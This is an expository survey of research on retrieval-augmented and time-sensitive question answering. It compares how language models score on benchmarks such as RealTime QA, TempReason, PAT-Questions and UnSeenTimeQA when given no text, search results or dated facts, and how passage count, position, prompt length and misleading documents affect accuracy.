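Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at failed searches in *RealTime QA* (2022), a year before FreshQA. Every Saturday they posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and immediately ran their systems on them. The main model was GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5. Its prompt contained the date, title and first two paragraphs of the top five articles from a Google search of those three outlets. The table covers 1,470 questions from June 2022 to June 2023.

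| GPT-3 | Multiple choice (%) | Writing its own answer, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 44.9 | 15.3 |
| With five passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | 43.9 | 13.3 |
| With five articles from Google | 66.5 | 34.6 |

The second row shows a small negative search gain, meaning old text gave slightly worse results than no text. The researchers scored 96.7% on 300 of the questions using Google, so the answers could be found by searching.

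A manual check of GPT-3's written answers from the first six weeks found that GPT-3 was right 52% of the time, search had failed to supply the answer 34% of the time, and GPT-3 had misread a usable article 13% of the time. Most of the errors came from search, and when the evidence was in the prompt, GPT-3 answered correctly about four times in five.

When the retrieved articles lacked the answer, GPT-3 tended to answer from them anyway. One question from the week of 8 July 2022 asked which head of state had just announced his resignation. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, although he was a head of government, not a head of state. Search returned five articles from 2016 to 2021 about Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, and university presidents and local officials. GPT-3 answered Cuomo. Without any articles, it had answered Shinzo Abe, so neither its memory nor the search results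 were recent enough. Kasai and colleagues argued that a system without adequate evidence should say so or search again.

They decided against restricting the search to recent articles because some of the quiz questions concern the past, and the right range varies from this week to this year. Searching late also reduced accuracy, which held up for about a day after the questions went online and then dropped substantially, presumably because "this week" in the question no longer matched the week of the newest articles.

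Adding dates to the prompt had mixed effects. Dating both the articles and the question raised GPT-3's multiple-choice score from 65.9% to 69.3% but didn't change its exact-match score. Without articles, dating the question lowered the multiple-choice score from 45.8% to 39.7%. The researchers suspected that such recent dates were rare in the model's training data. Hossain and colleagues found that a date helped recover the names of newer office-holders, but only when the model had already learned the newer name.

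The best systems on RealTime QA scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). In that study, the top chatbots scored about 95% on fresh questions written daily from the news.

RealTime QA and FreshQA test facts that change at different speeds. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Temporal Dimensions in Natural Language Queries* (Lauriola, 2026), an Amazon analysis, used a language model to label samples from both. About 63% of the RealTime QA questions had answers that were roughly a day or a week old, compared with about 4% in FreshQA. A hand check of 200 labels found 82.5% of this type correct, so the shares are approximate, but the gap is too large to be a labelling error.

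Lauriola also gave the RealTime QA questions to three open-weight models with no retrieved text. Guessing would score 25%.

| Kind of question | Number | Qwen3 32B (%) | Ministral 14B (%) | Ministral 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the latest state of affairs | 758 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 39.6 |
| Needs date arithmetic | 39 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 23.1 |
| Needs a comparison of times | 21 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
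| Answer about a day old | 303 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 36.3 |
| Answer more than a year old | 228 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 52.6 |

Questions that need calculation or comparison were harder than questions that need only the latest fact, which fits the distinction between temporal reasoning and knowing dated facts. But the groups are small, so one arithmetic question is worth 2.6 points, and the smallest model's 23.1% is nine correct answers.

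Qwen3 scored 59.0% on "latest" questions, but all three models were recalling old news. The benchmark's questions date from June 2022 to January 2024, as *NeoQA* (2025), a benchmark built on generated news events, points out, and the models are all newer than that. The prompt Lauriola used also gives no date, so a model asked what happened "this week" has to guess which week from the four options. *NeoQA* extended the quizzes to September 2024 and found that accuracy fell steadily on later questions, which it attributes mainly to the models' memory being less useful for newer events.

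## TempReason and PAT-Questions: facts supplied directly and facts found by search

Kasai and colleagues checked GPT-3's wrong answers by hand to find out whether search or the model was at fault. A less laborious method is to ask each question twice, once with the needed facts in the prompt and once with the model left to find them in a long text or in search results. If the model fails when given the facts, it has misread them or reasoned badly. The drop between the two scores measures how much accuracy the model loses when it has to find the facts itself.

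TempReason (2023) and PAT-Questions (2024) are related datasets that allow a comparison between supplying facts directly and finding them by search. Both draw on Wikidata, a volunteer-run public database that stores many facts with start and end dates. The models tested are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the method is still in use. *TEMPO* (2026), for instance, compares the documents a retriever finds with the ones a question needs.

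### Three levels of question

Tan, Ng and Bing (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models*, built TempReason from Wikidata records that each contain a subject, a relation, an object, a start time and an end time. One such record is that Lionel Messi played for FC Barcelona from 2005 to 2021. They kept a subject only if it had at least three dated facts of the same kind, such as three clubs or three jobs. Each subject in the test set has 5.4 facts on average, so a typical question has several plausible wrong answers that were correct at some other date.

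| Level | What the model must connect | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time and a time | What is the year after 2010? | 2011 |
| 2 | A time and an event | What team did Leo Messi play for in 2010? | Barcelona |
| 3 | An event and an event | What team did Leo Messi play for after Barcelona? | Paris Saint-Germain |

TempReason's Level 1 questions need no knowledge of the world, so ChatGPT's errors on them were failures of temporal reasoning alone. The March 2023 version got 99.6% of questions right when they involved only whole years, but only 30.5% in the main test, which asks for a date some years and months before or after another. Small T5 models reached 100% after training on 400,000 such questions, so the rule is learnable.

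### One question under three conditions

Tan and colleagues asked the level 2 and level 3 questions in three ways. One example is "What team did Leo Messi play for in May 2020?", and the answer is FC Barcelona.

With no text, the model sees only the question and has to remember Messi's career. With a Wikipedia page, it also gets the article about Messi, and has to pick out his clubs and their dates from everything else there. With the dated facts, it gets a short list instead:

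| Club | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Newell's Old Boys | 1995 | 2000 |
| FC Barcelona C | 2003 | 2004 |
| FC Barcelona Atlètic | 2004 | 2005 |
| FC Barcelona | 2005 | 2021 |
| Paris Saint-Germain | 2021 | still there |

Now the model only has to determine that May 2020 falls between 2005 and 2021. The researchers shuffled the facts so that their order gave no clue to the answer, and they estimated that people would score 100%.

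The table shows exact-match accuracy. FLAN-T5-Large and ChatGPT had no special training for the task. T5-SFT was trained on TempReason's training questions, and TempT5 is the researchers' improved version of it.

| Accuracy (%) | No text | Wikipedia page | Dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, FLAN-T5-Large | 0.5 | 9.4 | 57.3 |
| Level 2, ChatGPT | 6.5 | 8.5 | 47.5 |
| Level 2, T5-SFT | 1.4 | 14.8 | 82.6 |
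| Level 2, TempT5 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 84.8 |
| Level 3, FLAN-T5-Large | 0.4 | 8.1 | 36.3 |
| Level 3, ChatGPT | 12.0 | 17.0 | 49.5 |
| Level 3, T5-SFT | 12.1 | 19.7 | 78.2 |
| Level 3, TempT5 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 81.1 |

Adding the page raised ChatGPT's level 2 score by 2.0 points, which is only four questions because ChatGPT answered 200 per condition. Adding the list of facts raised the score by 41.0 points. The gap between the page and the list was similarly large for every other model, at both levels.

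Even with the list, ChatGPT got about half of the questions wrong, so reasoning was a serious weakness in 2023 as well. Training reduced this weakness considerably. TempT5's extra training included a penalty for answers that were true at a different date, and this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points with the list but by only 0.6 to 1.4 points with the page. Better reasoning helps little when a model hasn't found the facts. The remaining errors often involved months. Asked which position Hirofumi Yoshimura held in July 2019, TempT5 answered mayor of Osaka, although the list showed that he had left that job in March and become governor of Osaka Prefecture in April.

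In the closed-book setting, T5-SFT scored 12.1% on level 3 and 1.4% on level 2, but the higher score mostly doesn't come from remembering facts. Some level 3 questions ask which position a politician held before "Member of the 46th Parliament of the United Kingdom", and changing 46th to 45th usually gives the right answer. TempT5 got 51.4% of the questions about positions right and 0.6% of the others.

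### Why a whole page helped so little

Part of the answer is that the trained models were never given the whole page. Tan and colleagues capped their input at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. *RAR-B* (Xiao, Hudson and Al Moubayed, 2024) reused the dataset and reported average lengths, which imply that the attached page text averages about 1,750 words for level 2 and nearly 2,000 for level 3. The cap would cut more than half of a page that long, so for some questions the "Wikipedia page" condition left out evidence.

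Extra text also hurts performance when no information is missing, at least for the retrievers Xiao and colleagues tested. Each retriever had to pick the right answer from about 15,800 names, given the question alone, the question with the dated facts, or the question with the facts and the page. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right answer ranks nearer the top of the first ten results.

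| Retriever, level 2 questions | Question only | With facts | With facts and page |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral | 0.092 | 0.369 | 0.281 |
| GritLM | 0.112 | 0.576 | 0.335 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.110 | 0.398 | 0.272 |

All three retrievers accept up to 8,192 tokens, so most pages would have fitted. The facts were still in the input, placed before the page, but scores fell by between a quarter and two fifths. I wouldn't assume the drop is as large for models that write answers, because a retriever compresses all its input into a single vector, so padding probably hurts it more.

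### Several articles, and more than one date

Later in 2023 the same three researchers published a harder successor, Complex-TR, in *Towards Robust Temporal Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Tan, Ng and Bing, 2023). They call its harder questions "multi-hop", meaning that a question involves more than one time expression, as in "Where was Lynne Bowker educated 15 years before June 2005?" (the University of Ottawa). Some questions have several correct answers at once, and a model scores only if it gives all of them and nothing else.

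The long-text condition replaces the single page with the subject's Wikipedia article plus whatever the program could extract from the top ten Google results for the question. This text averaged 6.7 articles and about 93,000 words per question. People then read the articles for 500 of the test questions and kept the 329 whose answers the articles supported. Because the collected text contained the evidence for every question in the final test, the test measures how well models find it there.

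| Complete answers (%) | One time expression, facts | One time expression, articles | Several, facts | Several, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 61.5 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 31.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 19.6 | 51.6 | 14.0 |
| T5-large, trained for the task | 95.1 | 39.2 | 85.0 | 25.3 |

GPT-4 scored 47.5 points lower on the simpler questions when it had to find the facts in articles than when it was given them, and the trained T5 model scored 55.9 points lower. When GPT-4 was given the facts, extra time expressions lowered its score by 15.5 points. This drop shows a weakness in reasoning, but it is much smaller than the drop from having to find the facts.

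These models read only part of the 93,000 words. The T5 models in the table saw 1,024 tokens. The best system in the study read 100 passages of 100 words each, about a tenth of the text, and combined them before answering, much as Atlas does. Choosing those passages by how closely their meaning matched the question raised its score from 46.9% to 49.0% on the simpler questions and from 29.0% to 31.2% on the harder ones, a gain of three or four questions in each group. The gap between supplying facts and supplying articles therefore includes losses from evidence that never reached the model and from evidence that it received but didn't use, and the experiment can't separate the two.

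GPT-4 still made mistakes when it was given the facts. When asked where the physicist Hans Kramers worked in September 1931, it had a list showing him at Utrecht University from 1926 to 1934, at Delft from January 1931, and at Leiden from 1934. It answered Delft and Leiden. It apparently allowed for overlapping jobs but chose Leiden instead of Utrecht.

### Questions anchored to the present

TempReason's questions contain a date or a named event, but people usually ask about the present. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) takes TempReason's templates and replaces the date with "currently" and the named event with phrases like "the current team". To answer "Which team did Cristiano Ronaldo play for before the current team?", for example, a model must find his current club and then the one before it.

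The dataset has 2,882 single-hop questions like that one and 3,290 multi-hop questions. "Multi-hop" here has its more usual meaning of linking two facts. For example, answering "Who is the head coach of the team that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for currently?" requires finding the club and then the coach, and both can change. Each question is stored with a Wikidata query, so anyone can update the answers by running the queries again. FreshQA and RealTime QA rely on people to update their answers.

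In the search set-up, a program sent each question to Google Custom Search, a version of Google that other programs can use, and collected up to five Wikipedia pages. It cut them into 300-token passages, ranked these with BM25 (a word-matching formula) and pasted the top five into the prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to answer in a few words using the information in the passages. All the searches ran on 16 January 2024, and the accepted answers date from December 2023.

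Marking was fairly lenient for the five general models below. An answer counted as correct if it contained the accepted name or any alias listed in Wikidata.

| Accuracy (%) | Single-hop, memory | Single-hop, search | Gain | Multi-hop, memory | Multi-hop, search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.4 | 8.1 | +3.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 | +2.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 2.0 | 14.9 | +12.9 | 1.5 | 5.1 | +3.6 |
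| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 | 13.9 | +5.5 | 5.3 | 6.6 | +1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 12.7 | +5.3 | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.7 | 15.5 | +3.8 | 9.3 | 7.6 | −1.7 |

Search helped every model on single-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, it hurt GPT-3.5 and helped the four smaller open models, though Mistral's gain was about seven questions out of 3,290.

Outdated training data explains less of the low scores from memory than one might expect. GPT-3.5's training data ran to January 2022, so Meem and colleagues also marked its answers against the facts of December 2021, which it could have learned. It scored 13.6% on single-hop questions, only 1.9 points better than against the 2023 answers. The smaller models sometimes misidentified people. Asked which team Volodymyr Gerun plays for, three of them named a football club, though he plays basketball for the Sendai 89ers in Japan. GPT-3.5 answered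 correctly without search, and all five models did with search.

### Missing evidence, not length

Length can't explain why GPT-3.5 lost accuracy. Five passages of 300 tokens total 1,500 tokens, which all five models can take in. That is also a small fraction of the 93,000 words behind each Complex-TR question.

Low retrieval recall limited how much the passages could help. The evidence was among the five retrieved passages for 19.24% of single-hop questions and 15.40% of multi-hop questions, and the top passage contained it for 11.1% and 8.5%. A model that read perfectly and relied only on the passages could have scored no more than about 19% and 15%. GPT-3.5 scored 15.5% on single-hop questions, about four fifths of that maximum.

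Search failed on 84.6% of the multi-hop questions. If GPT-3.5 had answered these from memory at its usual rate of 9.3%, they alone would have given it an overall accuracy of 7.9%. Its actual accuracy with search was 7.6%, including the questions where search succeeded. So *b*, its accuracy without evidence, very probably fell below *c*, its accuracy from memory. The one other possible explanation is that search tends to fail on obscure subjects, where the model's memory is presumably also worse than average.

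For example, when asked who the previous head of government of India was, GPT-3.5 correctly named Manmohan Singh from memory. Given five passages that didn't help, it replied that the documents did not mention him, because it was following the instruction to use the passages. A prompt that allowed the model to fall back on memory might have prevented much of the loss, but Meem and colleagues didn't report a test of that.

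The evidence was probably on the web. For *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) asked three people to look for answers to dated questions from TempReason and two similar datasets, reading at most five articles per question. They found answers to 88% to 98.8% of the questions. Those questions were easier to search for than ones about "the team before the current team", which give a search engine few useful words. Still, the gap between 88% and 19% suggests that the automatic query and the choice of passages missed most of the evidence.

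Searching step by step worked better than a single search but worse than answering from memory. With ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up, GPT-3.5 scored 8.8% on the multi-hop questions. Its intermediate questions were often sensible, but it then retrieved the wrong fact, especially for questions with "previous" or "before". With no search and a prompt to reason in steps, GPT-3.5 reached 16.0%, slightly more than a perfect reader could have got from the retrieved passages.

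Products with live web access did little better at the time. On 50 multi-hop questions, Microsoft's New Bing got 9 right. GPT-4 with web access got 6 right and responded to 38 that the information wasn't available.

### Why the strongest model lost

Part of the reason is that, if a model gets nothing right when the evidence is missing, search raises its accuracy only if *a*, its accuracy with the evidence, is above *c* divided by *r*. On the multi-hop questions, GPT-3.5 had to get 60% of the questions with evidence right to match its accuracy without search. Flan-T5-XL, which got almost none right without search, needed 10%.

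Search also narrowed the gap between the models, since all of them depended on the same five passages. Multi-hop scores ranged from 1.5% to 9.3% from memory and from 4.7% to 7.6% with search. In the Gopher experiments, too, a small model gained more than the largest one, but here retrieval was so poor that the model with the best score from memory did worse with search. Smaller models didn't always gain more, though. On single-hop questions GPT-3.5 gained about as much as Falcon, the weakest of the 7-billion-parameter models, and Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, gained the most. Flan-T5-XL had the most room to improve and, judging by its scores on TempReason-style lists of facts, read fairly well for its size.

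The models also had trouble reading search results. José Ernesto Sosa played for Fenerbahçe before returning to Estudiantes de La Plata, but when asked for the team before his current one, all five models with search answered Estudiantes. A search engine would naturally return a passage about his current club, and the models copied from it without identifying the previous team.

Meem and colleagues also tested a T5 model that Tan's team had trained for temporal reasoning. The team's models had scored around 80% on TempReason when given the dated facts. On single-hop questions in *PAT-Questions*, this model scored 8.3% with the searched passages and 12.0% with the subject's own Wikipedia page. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because *PAT-Questions* uses words like "currently" that the model's training didn't cover, and the marking was stricter for this model. But the fall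 from about 80% to 8% is far too large for those differences to fully explain.

### Later models, and facts nobody could have memorised

A year after TempReason appeared, supplying a page of text helped much more. Uddin and colleagues gave GPT-4 150 questions from each of TempReason's two harder levels, with and without the relevant Wikipedia article. They then made two edited versions of the article. The first replaced the correct answer with a random name, so that Messi might play for "FC Aftermath" in 2010. The second also renamed the subject, so that the player became "Teo Tsiuri".

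| GPT-4 on TempReason (%) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 40 | 35 |
| Original article | 66 | 69 |
| Article with the answer replaced | 28 | 40 |
| Article with the answer and the subject replaced | 32 | 37 |

The original article raised GPT-4's scores by 26 and 34 points, while ChatGPT had gained 2 and 5 from a page. But most of GPT-4's gain disappeared on questions whose answers it couldn't have learned in training. Uddin and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had been answering from memory instead of reading.

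That explanation is reasonable for the third row, where memory and text conflict. The last row is harder to explain that way, because GPT-4 could have had no memory of Teo Tsiuri to conflict with the text. Perhaps it recognised the facts in the original article and so found them more easily. The editing may also have damaged the text, since a program swapped names only where they matched exactly, although the researchers checked by hand and judged such cases negligible. Either way, a score on real facts with the evidence supplied probably overstates how well a model reads about unfamiliar subjects, which are common in recent news.

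UnSeenTimeQA therefore uses invented events. Trucks and planes move packages between places, and the model has to work out where a package is at a given time. Each story has 25 to 33 events, and the stories differ in how much timing information they give.

| Average accuracy (%) | Start and end times | Start times and durations | Durations only | Durations only, some events overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
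| Gemma 2 9B | 61.4 | 61.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 92.9 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| People (15 questions per level) | 100 | 100 | 93.3 | 84.4 |

With explicit times, the two stronger models were close to perfect. When they had to add up durations to place an event, they got nearly half or more of the questions wrong. In a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes on the durations-only stories, 60% came from skipping an event in the chain. When events overlapped, 70% came from treating simultaneous events as if one followed the other. So a good model has much less to reason about when a search returns a passage with a plain date than when the passage places an event "eighteen months into her second term."

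Newer tests show a similar pattern. *A Question Answering Dataset for Temporal-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which presents the Chinese-language benchmark ChronoQA, found that accuracy dropped sharply on the 37% of its questions that need more than one document. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (July 2026) generated temporal problems of rising difficulty for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 67.0% of the easiest problems and 20.5% of the hardest, while a 32-billion-parameter model solved 67.5% and 29.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 54.5% to 8.0% well before the hardest level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 58.75%, slightly below the best models in the study. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably stay accurate on harder problems.

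## How many documents help: eleven models given 5 to 100 passages

GPT-4's score on FreshQA was still rising slowly at fifteen snippets, or about 700 words of search results. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models between 5 and 100 passages per question and checked, for each question, whether extra text turned a right answer into a wrong one. It sometimes did, but less often than tests with deliberately misleading text would suggest.

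### The set-up

Of the study's 1,891 items, 500 each come from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO (queries typed into the search engine Bing). Another 200 are customer-support questions from WixQA, which need long answers, and 191 are scientific claims from SciFact-Open that the model has to verify.

For Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the researchers split a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia at paragraph breaks into 20 million passages. The other three sets came with their own collections. One retriever, BM25, matched words, and the other, BGE, compared meanings. The researchers put the top 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages into the prompt in one of three orders: the retriever's own ranking, that ranking reversed, or a new ranking by a second model. Each question therefore had 36 prompts, and each model gave about 68,000 answers in addition to its closed-book answers.

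A short answer counted as right if it contained an accepted answer. If it didn't, three language models voted on whether it meant the same thing, and any two of them agreed about 92% of the time.

The models were three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. All of them could take in 100 passages.

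### Three ways to measure harm

The score on question q with k passages in order o is f(q, k, o), and the closed-book score is f(q, 0). On most questions, f is 1 or 0.

The no-degradation rate is the share of all cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the answer from memory:

NDR = share of (q, k, o) with f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)

Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as it was with every smaller number of passages. The smallest number, 5, has nothing to compare with and drops out:

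RSR = share of (q, k, o), k > 5, with f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every smaller j

Retrieval order robustness uses σ, the standard deviation of the score over the three orders:

ROR = average over (q, k) of 1 − 2σ

Take an invented question that a model answers correctly from memory:

| Passages | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

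Three of the six answers with passages are worse than the closed-book answer, so the no-degradation rate is 0.5. Of the five answers with 10 or more passages, the three at 25, 75 and 100 are worse than an answer with fewer passages, so size robustness is 0.4.

The order measure is crude on right-or-wrong questions, where it is almost exactly the share of cases in which order made no difference. If all three orders give the same result, the score is 1. If two give a right answer and one a wrong answer, σ is 0.47 and the score is 0.06. A score of 0.9 therefore means that order changed whether the answer was right in about one case in ten.

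The no-degradation rate counts only the answers that a model got right from memory but wrong with search. Search gain subtracts those losses from the newly right answers, so a high no-degradation rate doesn't guarantee a high search gain. A model could lose 10% of questions this way and gain 25%, for a search gain of 15 points. A model that is always wrong has no right answers to lose and scores a perfect 1 on all three measures, so Cao and colleagues also multiplied the geometric mean of the three by average accuracy.

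### What the eleven models did

With passages pasted into the prompt, every model had a geometric mean above 75% across the three measures, and the GPT models scored highest overall. Usually, then, models answered better with search than from memory, extra passages did no harm, and order mattered little. The exceptions still lowered scores considerably. Cao and colleagues calculated how each model would have scored if it had kept every right answer it produced with fewer passages. GPT-5 would have gained 8 points, and the smallest Qwen3 model would have gained 15, bringing that model close to GPT-5.

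That estimate is generous because it keeps the best answer so far across all three orders. By 100 passages a model has had eighteen attempts, and some of the right answers it later lost were surely lucky guesses. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, and commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even on their most predictable setting. Part of the measured fragility is therefore noise, which affects size robustness most because each answer must be at least as good as every earlier one.

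Size robustness was weakest on long answers, averaging about 0.47 on a 50-question sample from WixQA. Answers there are scored as fractions, so even a tiny drop counts as a failure. If the scores varied at random with no ties, the expected size robustness would be 0.29 (the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6). The models did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

The researchers tried four other ways of handling the passages. In one, the model first drafted an answer from memory, and the next prompt included that draft with the passages. This is roughly the fallback that GPT-3.5 lacked when it abandoned a correct answer about India's previous head of government. The draft made most models a little steadier, but it also made them use the passages less, and the best score across all passage counts fell for every family except Claude.

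Switching off step-by-step reasoning hurt the Qwen and GPT models badly, even on questions that need only one fact. Claude models did better when the passages arrived as the result of a search tool. When calling that tool was optional, Claude and Gemini called it over 99% of the time, the smallest Qwen3 87% of the time, and GPT-5 only 33%. The Qwen and GPT models became less accurate and less robust in this setting. Cao and colleagues suspect that the description of the tool in the prompt caused the decline, rather than the skipped searches themselves.

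### Which models lose as passages are added

Small models seem to have more to lose (15 points against 8), but large models can lose accuracy too. The first version of the study, from May 2025, used 1,500 questions, three prompting strategies and an older set of eleven models. The models that lost accuracy in some settings were large: Mistral Large, Command R+ (on Natural Questions) and Llama 3.1 70B (on HotpotQA with the meaning-based retriever).

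A newer test, *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports scores for each number of documents. It simulates the records of 30 workplace projects, including chats, emails, slides and charts, and leaves old versions in place after corrections. Each model answered 1,613 questions with the top 10 or top 50 records in its prompt.

| Accuracy (%) | 10 records | 50 records | Change (points) |
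|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.6 | 68.0 | +15.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.6 | 63.9 | +16.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 62.5 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 38.6 | 50.3 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.9 | 43.1 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 43.8 | +7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 23.6 | 25.0 | +1.4 |

Among the Qwen models, the gain from 40 more records shrinks almost steadily as the models get smaller. Going on to 100 records raised recall from 57.0% to 64.8%, but the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 25.0% to 22.2%, so the longer prompt hurt it more than the extra evidence helped. Some of this may be because a fifth of the records are images and small models read charts badly.

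Adding records also hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 87 questions that the records couldn't answer, where the right response was to say so. Its accuracy on these fell from 87.4% with 10 records to 74.7% with 50, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 65.5% to 72.4%. More text gives a model more chances to find the missing fact, but also to find something that only resembles it.

### Where the evidence sits

A long prompt can make a model's answers worse because of its length, the position of the evidence, or misleading content. These factors usually occur together, and separating their effects requires a fairly artificial experiment.

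In an earlier study, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lower in between. For GPT-3.5, the difference could exceed 20 percentage points, and in the worst positions the model did worse than with no documents at all.

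That result needs updating. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the set-up with 20 documents, placing the right one in five positions for 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap between the best and worst positions.

| Model | English (points) | Average of four languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
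| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst scores is two points, or about ten questions out of 500. Chance alone would produce some gap, so one this small might well be noise. The questions also come from Wikipedia, and a newer model probably knows many of the answers already. That would make its accuracy vary less with the number of passages, even if it were no better at reading them.

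Real search results may weaken position bias further. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found the bias marginal in practical systems, because distracting passages also land in the favoured positions at the start and end of the prompt, cancelling the advantage. This fits the limited effect of order in Cao's study and GPT-4's insensitivity to the order of its FreshQA snippets. However, *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, found that accuracy generally declined as the right passage moved down the ranked list, though larger models were less sensitive to its rank.

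### Length, with the evidence in plain sight

In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy and colleagues padded short reasoning problems with extra text and found that accuracy dropped long before the prompts neared the models' length limits. But padding also makes the evidence harder to find, so accuracy may have dropped only because the models missed it.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether long prompts lower accuracy even when the model can retrieve the evidence. They put everything needed to solve a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and essays by the investor Paul Graham in between as filler. Separately, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only a word-for-word copy. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000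 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them had fallen by 24.2%.

Accuracy fell more on simple sums. When the same model was given the values of 50 variables and asked to add three of them, it scored 96% without filler, but its score had fallen by about three fifths at 7,000 tokens.

Filler with no content can also lower accuracy. One prompt gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 blank spaces and a request for x3. The model repeated every condition correctly and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that it couldn't determine x3 because it lacked the value of x2. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so the only remaining difference was the greater distance between the evidence and the question.

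Larger commercial models varied a lot. With 7,500 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths problems, 2.1 on multiple-choice questions and nothing on the sums, while Gemini's maths score rose by 7.7 points. Claude 3.5 lost 41.7 points on the multiple-choice questions, and 67.6 with 30,000 blank tokens. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, as they do on position. The tasks that suffer require the model to do something with the evidence, so length alone probably hurts questions that require date arithmetic more than questions whose answer is in a single sentence.

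Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only that evidence. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, this raised GPT-4o's already high scores by up to 4%.

### Text that misleads

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured distraction by adding one irrelevant item to prompts from eleven existing tests. The item was a random document, an unrelated chat log or a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote for that particular question to look relevant without helping. The table covers two of the tests. SealQA has questions for which web search tends to return conflicting or misleading results, and Musique has questions that require linking several facts.

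| Accuracy (%) | SealQA, clean | SealQA, random document | SealQA, hard negative | Musique, clean | Musique, random document | Musique, hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 41.4 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8 | 41.2 | 31.7 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
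| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 36.0 | 32.3 | 21.1 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

Hard negatives (misleading documents) lowered scores much more than random documents in most rows. A model's strength didn't reliably protect it. Hard negatives barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro on SealQA but lowered its score by 50 points on Musique, while gpt-oss-120b lost about 20 points on each.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, is for the 8-billion-parameter model in the last row and compares harmonic means over all eleven tests. Low scores pull a harmonic mean down sharply, and this model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, which is still a severe drop of 45%.

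When prompts contained distractors, the models' accuracy fell as they spent more tokens on reasoning, apparently because they built on the misleading text. Letting the models use tools and work as agents raised their scores on clean prompts but lowered them on noisy ones.

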